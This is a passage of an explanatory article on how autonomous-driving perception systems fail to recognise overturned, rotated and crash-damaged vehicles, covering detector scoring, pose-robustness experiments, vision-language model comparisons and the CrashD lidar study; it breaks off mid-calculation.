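# Recognising overturned, rotated and crash-damaged vehicles in autonomous driving: failures, consequences and testing

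## How a self-driving car recognises other vehicles

Vehicle recognition in autonomous driving means finding the vehicles around a car and working out what each one is, where it is, which way it faces and how fast it is moving. Most of this is done by neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They recognise upright, intact vehicles well because almost all their examples show such vehicles. A truck on its side, a pickup being towed backwards or a car crushed in a crash looks unlike nearly all of these examples, and the networks can misclassify it, misjudge its position or miss it altogether.

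### From sensor data to braking

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules, each passing its result to the next: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. To see what the modules pass on, suppose a car is driving on a motorway at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), and another car is 60 metres ahead in the same lane, travelling at 25 metres per second.

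To recognise other vehicles, a self-driving car first collects data from its sensors. A camera produces a detailed grid of coloured pixels but does not measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves with millimetre wavelengths to measure an object's distance and speed. According to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis with all three sensors, radar stays effective in rain, fog and snow. Caesar and colleagues (2020) built the public driving dataset *nuScenes*. On Scale AI's listing, its lidar records up to about 1.39 million points a second but gives usable returns only to 70 metres, while its radar reaches 250 metres. In an example from Waymo (2021), camera and radar data first indicate that traffic is slowing far ahead, and lidar refines the response as the gap closes.

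The perception system turns these measurements into a description of the objects and free space around the car. Its central component is a detector. For the car ahead, the detector might output the label "car", a confidence score of 0.95 and a three-dimensional box. MMDetection3D, an open-source detection toolkit, stores such a box as seven numbers: three for position, three for length, height and width, and one for the direction the vehicle faces, but none for whether it is lying on its side.

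Each detection describes a single moment, so a tracker links them over time. The usual method, which *DINO-CoDT* (2025) calls the dominant framework, predicts where each known object will be in the next frame and pairs it with the new detection that fits best, based on box overlap, distance or appearance. The prediction often comes from a Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating motion from noisy measurements. In the example, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second, so at ten frames a second the tracker predicts that the car ahead will be 59.5 metres away in the next frame. If the car is then detected at 59.4 metres, the tracker adds that detection to the track and slightly corrects its speed estimate. If no detection fits, the tracker typically keeps predicting the object's position for a short while, then deletes the object.

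The prediction module receives the tracks and forecasts where each road user may go over the next several seconds. Because cars and cyclists move differently, a wrong label can make the forecast inaccurate even when the bounding box is right. The planner then uses the tracks, forecasts, map and route to choose the car's own path and speed. For example, if the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and is 60 metres behind another car travelling at 25, it has 12 seconds before contact and can slow gently. If the car ahead were stationary, the self-driving car would have two seconds. The control module converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

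Many cars also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it detects an imminent collision and the driver has not responded enough. Its threshold is deliberately high because a false alarm would make the car brake hard in traffic for no reason. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US crash investigator NTSB, describes the system on the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. It combines data from radar and a forward camera, and brakes only when confidence is high that the object is a hazard. The car's collision warning requires less evidence, and radar alone can trigger it for a moving object. A vehicle that the sensors detect with low confidence may therefore trigger only the warning, or nothing.

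### Driver assistance and automated driving

The consequences of a missed detection depend partly on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering body, defines the levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and the US road safety regulator NHTSA summarises them in *Levels of Automation*. At Level 2 (driver assistance), the system continuously steers and controls speed while the driver remains fully responsible. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area and needs no human driver.

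Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's FSD (Supervised) are both Level 2 systems because the driver must watch throughout, even though BlueCruise allows hands-free driving on certain highways and FSD can drive a whole trip to a chosen destination. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. When a Level 2 system misses an obstacle, the driver still has a chance to brake, but drivers do not always manage it, as when a Tesla ran into an overturned truck in Taiwan in 2020. A Level 4 car does not rely on a driver to brake, so SAE International counts crash avoidance as part of the automated system's job.

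### Classifying an image and detecting an object

Much of the laboratory evidence on vehicles in unusual poses comes from classifiers, which do a different and easier task than the one a self-driving car needs. A classifier assigns one label to a whole image or to a crop around one object. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier that spreads a probability over 1,000 labels and gives no position. A car needs a detector, which has to find every object in the scene and give each one a position, a box, a label and a confidence score.

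The difference between a classifier and a detector affects how far a result applies to driving. A classifier can only get an object's name wrong. A detector that labels an overturned lorry as a bus has made the same mistake, but the planner still receives the correct position of a large solid object and can brake for it. A missed detection is worse because the planner receives nothing, and a classifier's error rate does not show how often that would happen.

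### Pose and shape

An object's pose is its position and rotation relative to the sensor. A car can rotate about three axes through its middle. In the vehicle coordinates that Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use for *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of rare driving scenes, the x-axis points forward, the y-axis left and the z-axis up. Yaw is rotation about the z-axis, as when a car turns left at a junction. Pitch is rotation about the y-axis, as when a car hangs nose-down in a ditch. Roll is rotation about the x-axis, so a car on its side has a roll of about 90 degrees and a car on its roof 180.

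Alcorn and colleagues apply these rotations to a computer model of a vehicle by moving every surface point $v$ to

$$v' = R_{\text{yaw}} R_{\text{pitch}} R_{\text{roll}}\, v + T,$$

where each $R$ is a rotation matrix and $T$ shifts the whole object. The distance between any two points on the body stays the same. That gives a clean test for deformation, a change in the object's own shape: when a crash pushes the bonnet back towards the windscreen, distances within the body change, and no rotation will reproduce the result. Six numbers fix any pose, three for position and three for rotation. A crumpled front end has no such short description, which makes damage much harder to vary systematically in an experiment. Real wrecks often combine the two, for example a car on its roof with the roof crushed.

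In ordinary traffic, yaw can take any value because cars come from all sides, while pitch and roll stay within a few degrees of the road surface. A box format with yaw as its only angle therefore works well most of the time. A pickup towed backwards behind a tow truck has an ordinary shape and yaw, but it is unusual for a vehicle to move away from an observer while its front faces that observer.

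### How researchers score a detector

Researchers judge whether a detection is correct by comparing its box with one that a person has drawn around the real object. They measure the match with intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the two boxes divided by the total space they cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose a car 4 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high lies on its side. Its true box is now 1.5 metres wide and 2 metres high. A detector finds the car in the right place but gives it the box of an upright car. Each box has a volume of 12 cubic metres. They share 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 cubic metres and together fill 12 + 12 − 9 = 15 cubic metres, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 9/15 = 0.6. This detection counts as correct if the test requires an IoU of at least 0.5, but not if it requires 0.7.

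Average precision (AP) extends this to a whole test set. The scorer ranks the detections by confidence and works down the list. Precision at any point is the share of detections so far that are correct, and AP averages the precision reached at each real object, with zero for objects the detector never finds. (Benchmarks smooth the curve in slightly different ways.) Take a scene with three real cars, one of them the car on its side:

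| Confidence | What the detector boxed | IoU | Precision so far, if 0.5 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Upright car | 0.9 | 1/1 |
| 0.90 | Upright car | 0.8 | 2/2 |
| 0.70 | A shadow | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | Car on its side | 0.6 | 3/4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92. At 0.7, the car on its side no longer counts as detected, and AP falls to (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. A detector that missed that car completely would also score 0.67, although the difference would matter a great deal to a driver. Averaging also hides rare failures, since missing the only overturned vehicle in a test set of 1,000 lowers the score by about a tenth of a percentage point.

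### Rare examples and misplaced confidence

Training and test sets contain few overturned vehicles because collecting examples means waiting for accidents. Xu and colleagues searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs for rare and difficult situations. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers cut this to 0.03% of the total. Junctions, debris on the road and pedestrians are the largest groups in the resulting dataset, so overturned vehicles can be only a small part of it.

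Crash statistics also suggest that training data contains few overturned or badly damaged vehicles. The totals in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* work out to roughly one police-reported crash for every 530,000 miles driven in the US, and 72% of those crashes damaged property without injuring anyone. A car gathering data will come across wrecks more often than the crash rate suggests, because it also passes other people's crashes, but many of those wrecks will be upright cars with dents. Developers can't easily stage the missing scenes either. In *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events*, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) describe real accident datasets as rare and too small to train deep networks. They contribute ten crash sequences from a motorway near Munich, including one of a vehicle overturning, but they recorded these with roadside cameras and lidars, whose viewpoint differs from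 that of a car's own sensors.

Machine-learning researchers call an input unlike the training examples out-of-distribution. A network often gives such an input a low confidence score, but not always. When Alcorn and colleagues rendered vehicles and street objects in random poses, the classifier's typical confidence was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong, but some errors had scores above 0.7. The network also failed to recognise a flipped school bus, although it labels school buses extremely well from the front.

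The arithmetic behind the score allows this. A classifier of this kind computes a number $z_i$ for each label and converts the numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the numbers. With three labels, values of 3, 0 and 0 give the first label a probability of 0.91, and so do values of −7, −10 and −10. The probabilities of the listed labels must add up to one, and the list has no label for objects unlike anything in training. A high probability therefore means that one label fits better than the others, and it can occur even when none of them fits well. Detectors also usually discard candidates below a confidence threshold, so they miss an overturned truck if all its scores fall below that threshold.

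### Systems that learn to drive end to end

Since about 2024, some developers have moved from the chain of separate modules to end-to-end systems, which learn the whole task, from sensor data to driving, as one problem. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point to version 12 of Tesla's FSD, released in 2024, in which a single neural network replaced all the steps between camera input and vehicle controls. One good reason for the change, given in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is that engineers working on a modular system may tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. The two cases above that both score 0.67 are an example of this problem.

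The term "end-to-end" covers quite different designs. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes some methods that skip perception and prediction as separate steps and others that still learn object detection as a side task. Guan and colleagues find that many influential systems keep some explicit internal structure and count as end-to-end because developers train the whole system for the final driving task. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as favouring networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, and quotes Waymo's view that pure versions do not meet its safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a model that the company trains end to end but that still outputs explicit objects. One part fuses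 camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A slower vision-language model, which links images to general knowledge, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it.

End-to-end systems still face a shortage of examples. They usually begin by imitating human drivers, and Nebot and Berrio Perez acknowledge that imitation works poorly where relevant examples are sparse or absent. They expect larger fleets and a second stage of training, on rare events from the fleet and on simulated ones, to close much of the gap. That is plausible, but at the rate Xu and colleagues measured, a million miles of driving yields only about 300 miles of rare scenes of every kind, and simulation helps with overturned or crushed vehicles only if someone includes them. Where an end-to-end network produces no list of objects,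 nobody can count its missed detections or compute its AP, and a failure to recognise a truck on its side is visible only in the path the car takes.

For either design, we need to know how recognition fails when a vehicle is rotated or damaged, when such a failure causes harm, and how to test for it before the self-driving car is on the road.

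## Vehicles seen from unusual angles

A truck on its side is a familiar object seen from an unfamiliar angle, with its roof or underside facing the camera. Apart from the lighting and background, tipping the truck over changes the image in the same way as moving the camera would, so researchers treat both as changes of viewpoint. In their experiments, unusual viewpoints severely impair recognition in older networks and impair it much less in the best recent models, but only a few of these experiments involve detectors or real photographs.

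### Searching for poses that fool a classifier

In 2018 Alcorn and colleagues set out to test the image classifier Inception-v3 on objects in every possible pose. Existing photographs don't show a fire engine from every angle, so they used 3D models. They bought about 100 and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3 recognised reliably. Twenty are vehicles, including a school bus, a pickup and a trailer truck, and the rest include a traffic light, a park bench and a pair of jeans. Each model is a mesh of about 10,000 triangles on average, with a detailed image wrapped around it. A renderer, the kind of program that draws scenes in video games, uses the model, the lighting and the camera position to produce a flat picture for the classifier.

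The researchers first rendered each object upright at three distances, turning it in 30-degree steps of yaw, which gave 36 ordinary views per object. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these images correctly, slightly more than its 77.45% on photographs from ImageNet, the public dataset it was trained on. Poor rendering alone therefore does not explain its later errors.

Next they varied the pose and kept the object itself unchanged. In a random search, they drew yaw, pitch and roll uniformly from the full circle, and the object's position uniformly within the camera's view, at depths of up to 28 units. They rendered a million pictures of each object under each of three lighting conditions. Across the 30 objects, Inception-v3 correctly labelled a median of 3.09% of the pictures per object.

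A second search looked for poses that produce one particular wrong label $t$, such as "lawn mower" for a tow truck. Formally, the aim was to find

$$w^* = \arg\max_{w} f_t(R(w)),$$

where $w$ holds the six pose numbers, $R(w)$ is the rendered picture and $f_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $t$. An ordinary renderer offers no formula for how a slight turn of the object would change that probability, so the researchers measured the effect. They nudged each pose number $w_i$ up and down by half a small step $h$, rendered both pictures and computed

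$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h},$$

where $L$ is a loss that falls as $f_t$ rises. Then they moved the pose slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeated this 100 times. For the typical pairing of object and wrong label, this gradient search succeeded in 92% of trials, against 78% for random search. The random search is more relevant to road safety, since nobody tips lorries over to suit a classifier.

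The researchers also measured how small a rotation could cause an error. For each object they took 100 poses that the classifier had labelled correctly, changed one pose parameter at a time to 100 random values, and recorded the smallest change that produced a wrong label. The medians were 8.02 degrees for pitch, 9.17 for roll and 10.31 for yaw. Because only the smallest change that caused an error was recorded, other rotations of the same size may have caused none. The starting poses also came from the random search, so many of them were probably already unusual. The experiment therefore does not show that a car tilted by 8 degrees becomes unrecognisable.

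### What the 97% error figure means

The paper's best-known claim, that networks misclassify 97% of an object's pose space, is based on a median of 3.09% correct. The 97% figure would be a badly misleading estimate of how often cameras fail on the road, mainly because of how the poses were sampled. When all three angles are sampled uniformly, only 0.6% of the pictures show a vehicle within about 10 degrees of upright in both pitch and roll, including cases where half-turns in pitch and roll cancel out. A perfect score on those pictures would hardly have changed the result, yet nearly every vehicle on a real road is within that range.

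Distance also made the task harder. The ordinary views showed objects 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera, whereas at least 70% of the random poses put them farther away. An object takes up about a fiftieth as much of the picture at 28 units as it does at 4. Most correct answers were for objects close to the camera.

The scoring was also strict, because an answer counted only if it matched the exact label out of 1,000, and the list has separate entries for minivans, minibuses, police vans and moving vans. Confusing two of these would matter little in self-driving. Such mix-ups can't explain most of the errors, though, because the typical object received 240 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7. The test was also limited by its plain grey backgrounds, which had no road to give a clue, and by its use of Inception-v3, a 2015 design.

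The figure understates the problem for some vehicles because it is a median over all 30 objects, including several non-vehicles that were much easier to recognise. Inception-v3 correctly classified 49.88% of the umbrella pictures and 26.32% of the street sign pictures, but only 3.48% of those of the school bus, 0.86% of the pickup and 0.29% of the jeep.

Distance does not explain all of the failures. When the researchers kept 15 vehicles close to the camera and varied only pitch and roll, the classifier still labelled them correctly only in small parts of the range. They also collected 150 real photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and recreated them with the 3D models. Where the photograph showed an unusual view, the classifier also mislabelled 98.3% of the recreations. This network therefore fails on most steeply tipped vehicles. A test meant to predict road performance would have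 to weight each pose by how often it occurs.

### From classifiers to detectors

Alcorn and colleagues also tested YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different image dataset, on some of the same images. For each of 13 objects, they used 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of these poses. It succeeded on 81.03% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, so the two networks largely fail on the same poses.

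YOLOv3 did worse on the vehicles than this average suggests. It succeeded on only about 5% of the poses for the five vehicles (cars, vans, trucks and buses) among the 13 objects, and on 4 out of 1,350 for the school bus. The jeans and the umbrella, at nearly 70% each, raise the average.

To succeed in this experiment, YOLOv3 had to find a single object and label it correctly. The researchers did not check where it put the box. A school bus that YOLOv3 boxed correctly but called a truck would therefore count as a failure, as would a bus it did not report. The 75.5% does not show how common each kind of failure was.

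### Newer networks and real photographs

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, repeated the experiment with 38 newer classifiers and isolated the effect of rotation better. They chose 17 objects that a standard network recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, including a fire engine, a garbage truck, a jeep and a tractor. They kept each object centred at a fixed size, rotated it about one axis at a time, and showed it against plain grey and two suitable background photographs.

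In Abbas and Deny's results, all 38 networks did worse on the rotated objects. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop. It recognised the forklift in every orientation, but at 90 degrees it classified a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp.

Accuracy was lowest at around 90 degrees, which in roll means a vehicle on its side. It fell further when Abbas and Deny made the objects smaller as well as rotating them about all three axes. For most networks, the success rate on small, rotated objects was close to the success rate on small objects multiplied by the success rate on rotated ones. For example, a network that recognises 80% of small objects and 80% of rotated ones would recognise about 64% of objects that are both. This is a problem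 on motorways, where a car has to recognise an overturned truck while it is still far away and small in the image.

Abbas and Deny also tested networks on about 10,000 frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy fell less on these real images, averaging only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, and four networks lost almost nothing. The smaller drop may be partly because walking around an object mostly changes its yaw, and few of these people are likely to have filmed anything upside down.

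Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, built a harder test from real photographs of ten kinds of object, including cars and buses. The training set contained none of the poses in the test. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common classifier, fell from 83.9% to 76.1% on the unfamiliar poses. The mean AP (AP averaged over the kinds of object) of the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 40.6 to 30.4. The detector lost a quarter of its score and the classifier less than a tenth, which suggests that classifier results may understate the problem for cars.

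Both models did much worse when the background was unusual as well as the pose, with ResNet-50 scoring 43.5% and Faster R-CNN only 7.6. A lorry lying across three lanes is likely to be unusual in both respects. But these scores average over all ten kinds of object, and the training set had only about 8,500 images, far fewer than a company with a fleet of cars can collect. They are better evidence that the two difficulties compound than of how a production system would score.

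### People and networks on the same pictures

Some views are hard for anyone to recognise. A jeep seen from directly below could be almost any car. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and networks on the same pictures to find out how much of the error is avoidable. The pictures showed 51 rendered objects, upright and rotated, without a background. Each picture came with two possible labels, so guessing would score 50%. People either had unlimited time or saw the picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds before a flickering pattern replaced it.

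| Who or what chose the label | Upright, % correct | Rotated, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With enough time, people recognised the rotated objects as well as the upright ones. The five classifiers, which Ollikka and colleagues picked for their strength on unusual poses, scored more than 30 points lower on the rotated objects. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen because Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 had mislabelled them, which was somewhat unfair to the networks. On the rest, the classifiers averaged 80.0% and people were still close to 100%.

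People also found these views harder when their viewing time was limited. With 40 milliseconds to look, they were about as inaccurate as the classifiers, and with 150 milliseconds they recovered roughly two thirds of the lost accuracy. Without a limit they took 2.0 seconds on average, including the time to read the labels and press a key. A car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time, so a human driver does not recognise an overturned truck instantly either. However, people improve with a longer look, while a classifier of this kind does the same amount of computation on every picture.

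People and networks also made mistakes on different pictures. The networks tended to make the same errors as one another, such as labelling a stretcher a matchstick, apparently because its legs look like matches. People who had only 40 milliseconds to look usually got the stretcher right, but they often mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

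The last three rows of the table are vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored within about a percentage point of people with unlimited time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6%. By this measure, at least one family of models almost matched people at naming rotated objects. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that this may be because such a model can compare the picture with both labels before answering, as a person can, or because it learned from different data. All the vision-language models received both labels, but scores varied widely between companies, which suggests that the training data matters.

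Models did worse in later tests of related skills. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 vision-language models on objects moved, shrunk or rotated within a flat picture. GPT-4o named only 29.8% of the rotated objects correctly from 90 categories, and most of the other models scored below 10%. Rotation was probably not the cause, because GPT-4o did about as badly when only the position changed (31.5%). It also received the top score for consistency across angles, so it was about equally poor at all of them.

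Models released in 2025 still had trouble with rotation itself. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the angle of a rotated photograph. In a set of 50 photographs, there were only 5 for which both models got every rotation right. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) includes mental rotation puzzles. GPT-5 scored more than 60 points lower on three-dimensional shapes than on flat ones, and in one setting it did worse than random guessing.

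Changing the camera position causes similar problems. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether models can judge from pictures how far a task has progressed, and most did substantially worse when the pictures came from different viewpoints. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well general-purpose vision models could mark out household objects such as sinks and toilets, and their accuracy typically fell as the view moved away from the reference pictures. DINOv3 was among the most robust models, while SigLIP2 and TIPS became much less accurate at extreme angles.

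The best current models can therefore probably name a rotated vehicle in a clear picture about as well as a person can, and models newer than Gemini 1.5 may well do better. The evidence is much weaker on whether they can determine the vehicle's orientation, which a driving system also needs to do. None of these tests involves finding an overturned vehicle in a busy road scene, at a distance and within a fraction of a second. Large vision-language models, such as the one in Waymo's system, are also relatively slow.

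### Why unusual views cause errors

The simplest explanation for these failures is a shortage of training examples. Alcorn and colleagues took some of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same kind of object for the closest matches, and found nothing that looked similar. Abbas and Deny found that networks trained on about a million images did worst on rotated objects and that those trained on hundreds of millions or billions generally did best. But quantity alone is not enough, since SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion images, did no better than Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million. In the comparison with people, the SWAG network's accuracy fell from 100% on upright objects to 70.1% on rotated ones.

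Another explanation is that networks rely more on texture and small parts than on overall shape. A network that recognises a bus by its row of windows has few useful cues when the underside is in view instead. The stretcher and the matchstick fit this explanation, as do the results of *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025). Vision-language models in that study described common objects well but did much worse on 3D-printed copies with a similar shape but different texture and colour.

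Reliance on texture is probably not the main cause of failures on unusual poses, because training a network to ignore texture barely reduces them. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on pictures repainted in various artistic styles, which makes texture an unreliable clue. Faster R-CNN's score rose from 34.6 to 38.0 on unfamiliar textures, but only from 30.4 to 31.6 on unfamiliar poses, about the same as its gain on ordinary pictures. ResNet-50 became slightly worse on unfamiliar poses. Ollikka and colleagues point out that a proper test would vary the texture and the structure of the same 3D objects separately.

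The third explanation is that most networks learn from 2D images and never form a 3D model of the object. Zhao and colleagues compared two networks that estimate an object's pose. On unfamiliar poses, accuracy fell by 17.2 points for the network that treats the task as ordinary classification and by 9.8 points for NeMo, which contains an explicit 3D model.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Its test is to pick the odd one out of three pictures, two of which show the same object from different angles. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people scored 78.9 and DINOv2, which learned from unrelated single pictures, scored 28.5. VGGT, which uses DINOv2 as its first stage but then learned to predict depth and camera position from sets of pictures of the same scene, scored 83.0 without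 being trained on the test. However, the test involves matching shapes, so it does not show that VGGT would correctly name an overturned truck.

The first and third explanations fit together. A network with no three-dimensional model has to learn each view of a truck more or less separately, so it fails on views missing from its training data. A network that can relate one view to another should need far fewer examples. This would explain why very large datasets help but are an inefficient solution.

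### Training networks on more viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of adding unusual views to the training data. They used AlexNet, an older and simpler classifier, and added 1,300 misclassified pictures of each of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects of the same kinds it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned the particular objects it was trained on. The added pictures showed only one 3D model of each kind of vehicle, which gave the network little chance to generalise, so the result does not show that the approach fails at a larger scale.

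Developers routinely alter training pictures, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, but this does little to help models recognise objects rotated in three dimensions. Rotating a photograph of a car doesn't reveal the car's underside. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 was trained on rotated pictures and performs very well when the whole photograph is rotated, but it still makes errors when the object itself is rotated.

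A more targeted method searches during training for the viewpoints a model handles worst, then trains on those. This takes a lot of computation. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *Omniview-Tuning* that one such method, VIAT, needs around 400 hours of graphics-processor time for a mid-sized network and only 1,000 objects. Their own method needs less computation and works on models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions. They assembled 4.6 million captioned pictures of more than 94,000 objects, which eases the shortage of 3D models that limited Alcorn and colleagues.

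A model of this kind turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pictures with similar content should get similar embeddings. For each object, Ruan and colleagues compute a central embedding from all its views and find the few views that lie farthest from it. Training then pulls those outliers towards the centre while the model continues to match pictures with captions. In simplified form, it minimises

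$$L_{\text{caption}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in O_i} d(z_{ij}, c_i),$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the embedding of view $j$ of object $i$, $c_i$ is the object's centre, $O_i$ is its set of outlying views, $d$ measures distance and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Most of the original network stays frozen, which saves computation and protects what it already knows.

The largest version of OpenCLIP, an open-source copy of CLIP, improved from 53.2% to 69.8% on a benchmark of difficult viewpoints. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also rose slightly, from 75.2% to 77.3%. On real photographs of unusual poses, it improved less than on the viewpoint benchmark, from 52.4% to 57.3%, and a similar model, MetaCLIP, fell from 58.9% to 57.0%. Accuracy also fell on some other tests, such as sketches, where the smallest OpenCLIP model went from 53.6% to 45.8%.

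Ruan and colleagues rendered their 3D models only from the side or above, so the computer-drawn part of the collection shows almost no undersides. A developer who wants a network to recognise a car on its roof would also need to render views of the underside, using many different car models and realistic road scenes.

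## Vehicles deformed by crashes

Crash damage changes a vehicle's shape, so training a network on more views of intact cars does not prepare it for a wreck. Most evidence on how much this matters comes from simulated crashes and lidar. In those tests, damage sharply lowers the detectors' scores, mainly because their boxes fit the cars less well. The detectors miss only a small share of the damaged cars. Much less evidence comes from cameras, and almost none from real roads.

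### How a lidar detector finds a car

A lidar measures distance along a fixed set of directions. The lidar used for KITTI, a driving dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, has 64 beams spread over 28 degrees vertically (Wang, Chen et al., 2020, *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*), so they are about 0.44 degrees apart on average. At 20 metres, neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface about 15 cm apart, so a car 1.5 metres high receives about ten rows of points. At 40 metres it receives about five.

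The detector has to identify a car from the arrangement of these points. PointPillars, a widely used detector, divides the scene into vertical columns and summarises the points in each column as a list of numbers. These lists form a map of the scene from above, in which the network detects patterns typical of cars and draws a box around each car. Another detector, Second, uses small blocks instead of columns. A third, Part-A2, also predicts which part of the car each point belongs to.

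On an intact door, the lidar points lie in smooth, regular rows. Where the door is dented, each beam keeps the same direction but travels farther before it hits the surface, which changes the distances between neighbouring points. A bonnet bent upwards produces points where a car normally has none. The detector learned its patterns from intact cars, so the damaged surface matches them less well.

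A second difficulty is that the lidar scans only the near side of a car. As Wang and colleagues point out, a detector has to estimate from its training how far the box extends behind the visible surface. Suppose a crash has pushed in the back of a car by half a metre, and the lidar scans the car from behind. If the detector sizes the box for a car of normal length, the box will probably extend half a metre too far. *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that detectors trained on one dataset and run on another overfit most on the surface that usually faces the sensor. Visible damage changes this same surface, which is another reason to expect errors.

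### The CrashD experiment

Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021), in *3D-VField*, created a dataset called CrashD to measure the effect of damage by itself. They used BeamNG, a driving simulator with realistic physics, to crash vehicles into 12 ordinary car models and 7 rare ones, mostly old cars. Some crashes were to the front or rear and others to the side. The researchers set the intensity of each kind (light, moderate or hard) by giving the striking vehicle a shorter or longer run-up.

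They then placed between one and five damaged cars in an empty car park and scanned them with a simulated copy of KITTI's lidar. They repaired the cars, put them back in the same places and scanned them again. The dataset has 15,340 scenes and 46,936 cars, half of them damaged. Since every damaged car was also scanned in the same place after repair, a difference in score between damaged and repaired cars can't be due to distance or car model.

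Lehner and colleagues trained three detectors on KITTI and ran them on CrashD without further training. These are the results for the ordinary cars, with AP on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Detector | AP, undamaged | AP, damaged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 65.20 | 43.67 | 21.53 |
| Second | 72.73 | 56.74 | 15.99 |
| Part-A2 | 83.05 | 63.25 | 19.80 |

Harder crashes lowered the scores more. For ordinary cars hit at the front or rear, PointPillars' score fell from 59.6 to 46.5 after light crashes and from 60.6 to 28.6 after hard ones. For side impacts, it fell from 65.5 to 57.9 after light crashes and from 67.3 to 40.2 after hard ones. Front and rear crashes may have been worse because the damage always faced the lidar, so these cars appear mostly end-on and the detector has to guess their length. However, Part-A2 lost about as much in side impacts as in the others, so viewpoint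 is not the whole explanation.

CrashD is easier than a real road in some ways, because every car is 10 to 40 metres away, nothing blocks the view, and there are no trees or poles to confuse with a car. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 40 metres in 1.3 seconds, so the dataset does not test the distances at which a car on a motorway needs to start braking. Distance makes a large difference even for intact cars. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested the PointRCNN detector on KITTI, its AP was 84.9 for cars within 30 metres and 12.0 for cars 50 to 70 metres away. This drop may be partly because KITTI has few labelled cars at the longer range.

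In other ways CrashD is harder. About a third of its damaged cars have been through a hard crash, and all of them have the damage facing the sensor. On real roads, many damaged cars have only dents, and some are visible only from their undamaged side.

### Misplaced boxes and missed cars

The fall from 65.20 to 43.67 does not mean that PointPillars missed another 22% of the cars. AP is not a miss rate, and the researchers counted a detection as correct only if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.7. That is a strict test for a three-dimensional box. Suppose a detector finds a car 4.6 metres long and gives it a box of exactly the right size and direction, but 0.9 metres too far forward. The two boxes share 3.7 metres of length and together cover 5.5 metres, so

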